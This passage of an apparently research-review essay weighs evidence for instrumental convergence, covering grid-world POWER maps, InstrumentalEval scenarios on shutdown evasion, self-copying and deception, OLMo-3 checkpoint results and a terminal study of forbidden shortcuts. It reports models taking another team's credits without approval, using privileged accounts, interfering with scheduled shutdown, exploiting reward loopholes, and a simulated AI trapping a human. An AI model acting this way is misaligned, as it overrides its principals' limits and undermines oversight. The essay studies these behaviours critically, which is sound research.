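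Results from real games would be harder to interpret. An achievement for winning a war may reward influence, courage and finishing the chapter at once. Deleting the achievement's points removes the agent's reason to visit the chapter, so the agent's power could fall even if the points had little to do with power. A second copy of the game, with the same number of points deleted from scenes without power labels, would show how much of the fall comes from having fewer points.

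The artificial conscience that Mujtaba and colleagues used seems to be the closest anyone has come to this in text games. But it penalised options that looked harmful or power-seeking, rather than leaving them unrewarded. A large enough penalty would make an agent refuse the title in all three versions.

### Changing how far ahead an agent looks

Power may not rise with γ when it is a means, and it may change with γ when the game rewards it directly, so neither of the table's predictions is reliable in general. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) works through two forks in which γ alone determines the best choice. At one fork, the agent can take 10 points now or 200 points four moves later. The later prize is worth 200γ⁴, which is 5.12 when γ is 0.4 and 12.5 when γ is 0.5, so the agent switches to it at a γ of about 0.47.

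At the other fork, the agent chooses between 10 points now and a branch that gives 0 points, then 50, then −50. That branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very impatient agent takes the 10 points because the 50 are too far away, and a very patient one does so because it gives nearly full weight to the loss that follows. Similarly, if seizing a throne earns points in the next chapter but causes a revolt in the one after, a longer horizon could make an agent less interested in the throne, even when the throne is only a means to points.

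Rewarding power directly can also make power-seeking increase with the agent's horizon. If a game awards an achievement in its last scene for being the most powerful person in the world, only a patient agent will work towards it from the first chapter. The horizon test therefore distinguishes direct reward from usefulness only where the points for power arrive immediately.

Changing γ also affects how well an agent learns. In one of Samiei and colleagues' grid tasks, agents collected 40 scattered rewards. They did best with values of γ that corresponded to looking about 16 or 32 steps ahead, and more patient agents did worse. A patient agent in a text game might therefore gain less power because it plays badly, so researchers should compare agents with similar scores.

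### A key without a door

The closest test of what happens when a useful item becomes useless comes from a grid world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes described in text. In one set of mazes, the model needed a key to open a locked door on the way to the goal, and it collected the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model collected it in 17% of runs.

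We would expect the fall from 100% to 17% if the key had mostly been a means to an end. The remaining 17% is harder to explain. Of the suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key, though some would have done so by accident. In another set of mazes, the model could choose between two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference would have done so about half the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%).

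Nobody had trained the model to score points in these mazes, so points there can't explain why it pursued useless keys. It may have learned from ordinary text that keys tend to matter. A DRRN agent in a text game could similarly keep seeking a power out of habit after the reward changes. Researchers would therefore want to measure its behaviour straight after the change, to detect habit, and again after retraining, to see whether the agent still has a reason to gain the power.

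### Maps of POWER in small worlds

Another group did vary the reward many times in a fixed environment, but used grids instead of stories. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) is the last of three posts about these experiments. The posts appeared on the discussion site LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. The group did the work at Gladstone AI, a company Harris co-founded.

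In the simplest experiments, one agent on a grid can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring cell. The researchers gave every cell a reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, calculated the optimal policy, and repeated this with many sets of rewards. They then used Turner and colleagues' formula to calculate each cell's POWER.

When γ is close to 0, only the next cell's reward matters, so POWER on a three-by-three grid is easy to calculate by hand. From a corner, the agent can stay where it is or move to either of two neighbouring cells, which gives it three options. The highest of three randomly drawn rewards averages 3/4, so that is the corner's POWER. A cell in the middle of an edge has four options and a POWER of 4/5, and the centre has five options and a POWER of 5/6.

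In a maze, an agent with a γ of 0.01 had the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends, and a junction's location in the maze made little difference. With γ at 0.99, POWER was highest around a few central cells that were not far from any part of the maze. The animation of this change makes small differences look as stark as large ones, because its colours run from the lowest to the highest value in each frame. By Turner and colleagues' bound for reversible moves, neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01 when γ is 0.99, so a patient agent loses very little POWER by being a few steps from the centre.

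### Agents with unrelated goals

The more striking result came from experiments with two agents, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI that learns much faster. The researchers calculated the human's best policy while the AI moved at random. They then fixed that policy, so the human never adapts, and calculated the AI's best policy against it. Each agent's POWER is its average value when both follow these policies, with the same corrections as before.

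Two agents on the three-by-three grid can occupy 81 combinations of positions. When the agents had identical rewards, their POWER was identical in every combination. When their rewards were independent, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5, so positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. This conflict disappeared only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. The researchers call this pattern instrumental misalignment by default.

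Harris reports the same pattern in a maze of 31 cells, but it changed when a new rule stopped the agents from occupying the same cell. Short-sighted agents both had less POWER when they were next to each other, which gave them a shared reason to keep apart and made the conflict milder. For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The AI had the most POWER when it was in a position to trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose, and it surprised the researchers.

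The basic result, a correlation of −0.5, depends on giving each agent a reward based on both agents' positions. For example, the human might get 0.9 for standing in a corner while the AI is in the centre, and 0.1 for standing in the same corner while the AI is anywhere else. Whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, neither could affect the other and the correlation over the 81 combinations would be exactly zero.

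It is sometimes reasonable for agents to have preferences about each other's behavior, since people do care what others do. But "unrelated goals" suggests that neither agent cares what the other does, which is not true of these agents. The corridor is a better example of conflict because one agent physically blocks the other, although the AI probably gains from the trap partly because it has preferences about where the human is.

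### "Direct experimental evidence"

The researchers describe their results as "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". The word "experimental" could mislead, because no agent learned by trial and error. The researchers used value iteration, which starts with a complete map of the environment and repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that follow it, until the values settle. This solves the task to any desired precision. The corridor shows that the method can give surprising answers, and it is useful for working out what a definition implies when the algebra is too hard, but it doesn't show what an agent would learn from experience.

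The experiments also measured how valuable positions were, not how often agents went to them. In Thorstad's terms, the maps bear on Goal Realization, the claim that some things are useful for many goals, and not on Goal Pursuit. In reply to a reader, Harris suggested recording POWER along an agent's route to see whether it rises as the agent moves to a junction and falls as it heads for its final goal. That would be much closer to the test the theorems require.

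Harris is more cautious in the last post, which says that the conclusions rest on "anecdotal examples" rather than "a systematic investigation". The three posts cover a handful of the hundreds of experiments the researchers ran. They show that these patterns can occur, but not how common they are across environments.

The method could still be useful for text games. After the posts, Harris and simonsdsuo released POWERplay, a free software package. A choice-based game with 2,000 scenes has a known map, so software of this kind should be able to calculate POWER for every scene. Researchers could then compare those values with the annotators' labels before training any agents.

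### How far a result should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare the value of these experiments. For two competing explanations, it can be written as

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result under the first explanation ÷ its probability under the second)

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that agents in the games gain power because it is useful and that they gain it because the games reward it directly. They then learn that trained agents gained more power than random ones. Suppose the probability of that result is 90% if the first explanation is right and 85% if the second is. (All the probabilities here are illustrative.) The odds in favor of usefulness then rise from 1:1 to 90:85, or about 1.06:1, which raises confidence in it from 50% to 51.4%.

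The same result is much stronger evidence about whether training affects power at all. If someone thought the result had only a 20% chance of appearing when training makes no difference, it would favour the usefulness explanation over no effect by 4.5 to 1, and the payment explanation over no effect by almost as much. A high score can therefore be good evidence that training affects power without showing which explanation is right.

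Testing more games of the same kind would raise confidence in usefulness only slowly. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise it from 50% to about 64%. The way the benchmark's creators chose the test set means that the ten games in Mujtaba and colleagues' study are not independent, so the true gain would be smaller.

The POWER maps do even less to distinguish the two explanations. They follow from the rules of the grid and the way the researchers sampled the rewards, so someone who thinks text games reward power directly should expect the same maps as someone who thinks power is useful in them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the maps don't change the odds between the explanations.

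Researchers could remove the points for power and retrain the agents. If agents seek power because it is useful, there might be an 80% chance that the retrained agents still gain much more of it than random agents. If they seek it because the games award points for it, the chance might be 10%. That result would therefore multiply the odds of the first explanation by 8, raising confidence in it from 50% to 89%. If power fell to the random agents' level instead, which would have a 20% chance under the first explanation and 90% under the second, confidence in the first would drop from 50% to about 18%.

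That experiment wouldn't rule out another explanation, that agents gain power merely by staying in the story longer, because such agents would also keep gaining power after the points were removed. If power is 80% likely to stay high whether agents gain it this way or because it is useful, the result can't distinguish between the two explanations. Making power useless for later choices could, since agents that gained power as a means should then stop, while agents that gained it by surviving should continue.

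## Instrumental behaviour in language models trained by reward

Developers train language models by rewarding correct answers to maths and programming problems, which is roughly like training an agent in a game that gives no points for power, since money and influence earn no reward. If training on reward made models seek power whatever the reward was for, the tendency should grow as training goes on. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. By the end of training, a judge counted the model's answers as instrumental less than a third as often as just before reward training began.

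### What the reward was for

*Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, describes three stages of training after the model has learned from general text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to prefer a strong model's answer to a weak model's. It earns rewards for its own attempts only in the third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

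In RLVR, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker scores each one. Training then uses

advantage of an answer = its reward − the average reward of the group

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 each, while the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

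About 29% of the roughly 105,000 prompts were maths problems, 29% tested whether the model followed precise instructions, 22% were programming problems and 20% were general chat. For chat, the reward was another language model's rating of the answer's quality, from 0 to 1, even though the method's name refers to verifiable rewards.

None of this rewards power, and very little of it makes power useful. A model solving an equation can't improve its score by acquiring money. In the game about the noble title, the title earns no points and doesn't open the library. Omohundro's argument applies only where resources help with the goal, so a fall in power-seeking wouldn't refute it, though it would count against the cruder idea that any reward training makes models more power-seeking.

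### A test of what models write

Alparslan and colleagues used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios. Yufei He and colleagues published it in 2025 to study whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Comparing finished models can't easily answer this question, because models from different developers also differ in size, data and much else. Following one model through its training avoids most of these differences.

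The scenarios cover six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The model only writes an answer, with no real system to hack or shutdown to evade, and a second model judges whether the answer shows the behaviour. In one scenario, an AI is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the model has to describe the AI's plans, including any steps that people might not notice straight away. A model that lists covert steps may be inclined to act covertly, or it may list them only because the prompt called for them.

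The overall rate also depends on the mix of scenarios. UK Government BEIS's *InstrumentalEval*, the documentation for a public version of the test, reports that GPT-4o gave instrumental answers in 54% of scenarios, as judged by GPT-4o itself. The rate was 95% for evading shutdown and zero for deception. The published percentages imply that shutdown and self-copying account for 33 of the 76 scenarios and 30 of GPT-4o's 41 instrumental answers. A test with fewer shutdown scenarios would have given the same model a much lower score.

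Small changes in wording matter even more. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) ended each scenario with a short instruction either to put finishing the task ahead of interruptions or to be transparent and accept being overridden. Qwen3-30B Instruct's rate of instrumental outputs was 81.69% with the first instruction and 2.82% with the second. Hoscilowicz uses "instrumental" to label a kind of output and doesn't infer intent from it. Alparslan and colleagues likewise say that a positive result doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

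### The rate during training

Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 checkpoints (saved copies of the model): one after supervised training, one after DPO, 13 during RLVR and the final model. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers, of 76 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
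| After DPO, before any reward training | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| RLVR step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise early in RLVR followed by a fall, but the rise is doubtful. Most of the increase from 25.0% to 46.1% happened during DPO, when the model wasn't earning rewards for its own answers. The rate then stayed between 34% and 41% until it jumped at step 200, and it was back at 38.2% by the next checkpoint. The peak is six answers above the DPO level, and it is the highest of 13 RLVR checkpoints, one of which would be highest by chance alone.

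The later fall is more convincing, because the rate drops at every checkpoint after step 275. For the change from supervised training to the final model, the abstract gives p-values of 0.015 from a paired t-test and 0.03 from a Wilcoxon test. The body gives 0.009 and 0.02 for what seems to be the same comparison. All four values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison understates the fall during reward training itself, which started with the DPO model's 29 instrumental answers and ended with 9.

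The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, OLMo-3-32B-Think, from 35.5% after supervised training (interval 25.0–46.1%) to 22.4% at the end of training (13.2–32.9%), with p-values of 0.034 and 0.029. Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the checkpoints in between, so it isn't known whether DPO raised the rate there too.

### One judge and unfinished answers

Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored all of the 7B model's answers as a check on GPT-4o's scores. The two judges agreed on 68.75% of answers on average, ranging from 55.26% at step 200 to 88.16% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the final model's answers are easier to classify.

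The published figures point to a less reassuring explanation, which is that Gemini may have judged almost no answers to be instrumental. In that case, the number of answers on which the two judges agreed would be close to the number that GPT-4o judged not to be instrumental. The two numbers are identical at ten of the 16 checkpoints and never differ by more than three. Both are 57 after supervised training and 67 for the final model.

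The average gap between the judges' scores also matched GPT-4o's own average score, at 0.303 after supervised training and 0.224 at the end. Gemini therefore seems to have scored nearly every answer at about zero, either because it was far more lenient or because of an error in recording its scores. In both cases, agreement rose only because GPT-4o flagged fewer answers, and the evidence for a fall comes from GPT-4o alone.

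Another difficulty is that Alparslan and colleagues cut each answer off at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This model reasons at length before it answers, and *Olmo 3* reports an average of more than 10,000 tokens per attempt during reward training. If its answers to the scenarios were even a third as long, GPT-4o was often judging unfinished reasoning. A model that had learned to restate the problem for its first thousand tokens would get a lower score, whatever it recommended afterwards.

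If the fall is real, its cause is unclear. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a narrow reward gives a model little incentive for broad instrumental strategies, which would explain why the rate didn't rise but not why it fell. They also point to limits on how far training can move a model from a reference version, but OLMo-3's developers left the usual penalty for such movement out of RLVR. The chat rewards are another possible cause. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model's learned tendency to pursue what its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. A model that had learned what one language-model judge rewards might write answers that another rates as harmless. The test would then show a change in what the model writes, but its behaviour with real tools could be quite different.

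### Shortcuts in a working environment

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models real tools in a simulated computer terminal and scored what they did. The models worked on seven office-like tasks, such as submitting a computing job before a deadline or keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts include taking another team's credits, using an account with more privileges and interfering with a scheduled shutdown.

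The prompt describes the job but doesn't mention the shortcut or tell the model to succeed at all costs, which removes much of the encouragement in InstrumentalEval's scenarios. The model encounters the shortcut, and the rules on using it, by reading files and trying tools. A program then checks the state of the machine to see whether the model took the shortcut, so a model can't get a positive score just by writing about it.

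Each model attempted each job three times under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The counts for each condition follow from the totals and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
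| Baseline with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline with vague rules about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The two conditions that permitted the shortcut come close to the experiment that makes the noble title useless, since they differ only in how useful the shortcut was. The fall from 17 runs to one is good evidence that the models took the shortcut because it helped with the job, not because they generally sought extra credits or privileges.

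Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. In one blocked job, the permitted steps left a cloud budget 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team without the finance department's approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. The models completed only 12% of the blocked jobs, so most runs ended more like GPT-5.5's.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also had language models review the records of all 86 positive runs. The reviewers found a shortcut aimed at the assigned job in 83 of them, and the other three look like scoring errors. In 74 of the 83, the tested model had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the rules before it acted.

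A follow-up tested the two Gemini models, which had produced 57 of the 86 cases, on the three jobs with the most shortcuts. With the official procedure blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers provided an approved way to report that the job was blocked, the models took the shortcut in four runs and ended the other 14 with a report. Reminding them to report problems instead of breaking the rules also reduced the number to four. The models seem to have been trying to bring the job to an accepted end, and when a report counted as one, they usually no longer needed the credits.

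This is instrumental behaviour in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't show convergence. Each shortcut helps with one job, and the models didn't gather resources in one job for use in another. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues write that the behaviour doesn't confirm the convergence thesis, and they found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. The models' rates ranged from zero for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. These results can't show whether reward training matters, because the models are finished products that differ in many ways besides their rewards.

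### Imitation of training text

Language models are trained on many texts about people who seek money and power, and about fictional machines that refuse to be switched off. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that models can copy such strategies from their training text. They also criticise tests that place a model in a menacing story and then treat the role it plays as its own inclination. To illustrate a control that is missing, they imagine giving a model conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If the model wavers as much over dessert as it does between finishing a task and shutting down, its wavering about shutdown may have little to do with survival.

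In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of text directly by training language models from scratch on different collections of documents. They asked the models to choose between two actions, one of which was a misaligned action, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, that is useful for many goals. None of these models had received reward training.

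| Training text | Misaligned choices | Misaligned choices on topics the added documents didn't target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight preference for the aligned action. No reward was used, so reward can't explain the differences between the rows. The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text, yet the ones about well-behaved AI had a large effect even on topics they didn't target. The ones about misaligned AI had no effect on those topics, so models don't simply copy whatever they read most about. Removing text about AI still leaves plenty of text about ambitious people, which may account for some of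 the remaining 31%.

OLMo-3's rates fit this explanation well. Before any reward training, the model gave instrumental answers to a quarter of the scenarios after supervised training and to 38% after DPO. Those answers must have come from the text it had learned from and from the prompting of the scenarios themselves. Reward training can't have created the tendency, though it may have weakened it.

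One way to separate copying from calculation is to remove future rounds, much as setting γ to zero removes the value of future rewards in the games. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes a test in which models weigh their performance in a game against consequences such as restricted capabilities. If a model avoids a restriction only because it would hurt later play, it should stop avoiding it once it is told that this is the last round. GPT-5's aversion to restricted capabilities lost statistical significance in the last round, but the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, so most of it may have remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses persisted, and the Claude models' became stronger. Learned aversions explain these last two results better than planning does.

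The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a larger comparison, with 23 models in 11 environments. It varied six features that should matter to an agent with instrumental goals and six that should not. The two groups were about equally useful in explaining when models took unauthorised actions. So incentives affect how language models behave, but much of the behaviour that looks strategic is a response to features that should not matter to an agent with instrumental goals.

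### How the designs compare with the games

| | Trained agents in the games | OLMo-3 on InstrumentalEval | *Instrumental Choices* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did training reward? | Points in the same game | Maths, code, following instructions and well-rated chat | Varies between the ten models |
| Could power help during the test? | Yes, in some games | No, the model only writes an answer | Yes, the shortcut can finish the job |
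| Could training text have taught the behaviour? | Only slightly | Yes | Yes |

The games have an advantage in the last row. Although a DRRN agent reads its options through a language model, it doesn't start with a tendency to play ambitious characters. If it gains more power than a random agent, the cause is in the game and the training.

The games provide weaker evidence on the first row, because their points can reward power directly. Similar rewards have also changed how language models behave. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. The model learned to betray, and it became more selfish in other tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four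 training games with loopholes that earn reward. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

In both of these studies, the unwanted behaviour itself earned the reward, as the title does in the Payment version of the game. In OLMo-3's training, by contrast, power neither earned reward nor helped the model get it. The convergence thesis is about the case in between, where resources earn no reward themselves but help with many different tasks. To test that case, researchers could train a language model on long, varied jobs in which a larger budget or wider access makes success more likely. They could then compare checkpoints saved during training to see whether later ones gather more of these resources than a new job requires.
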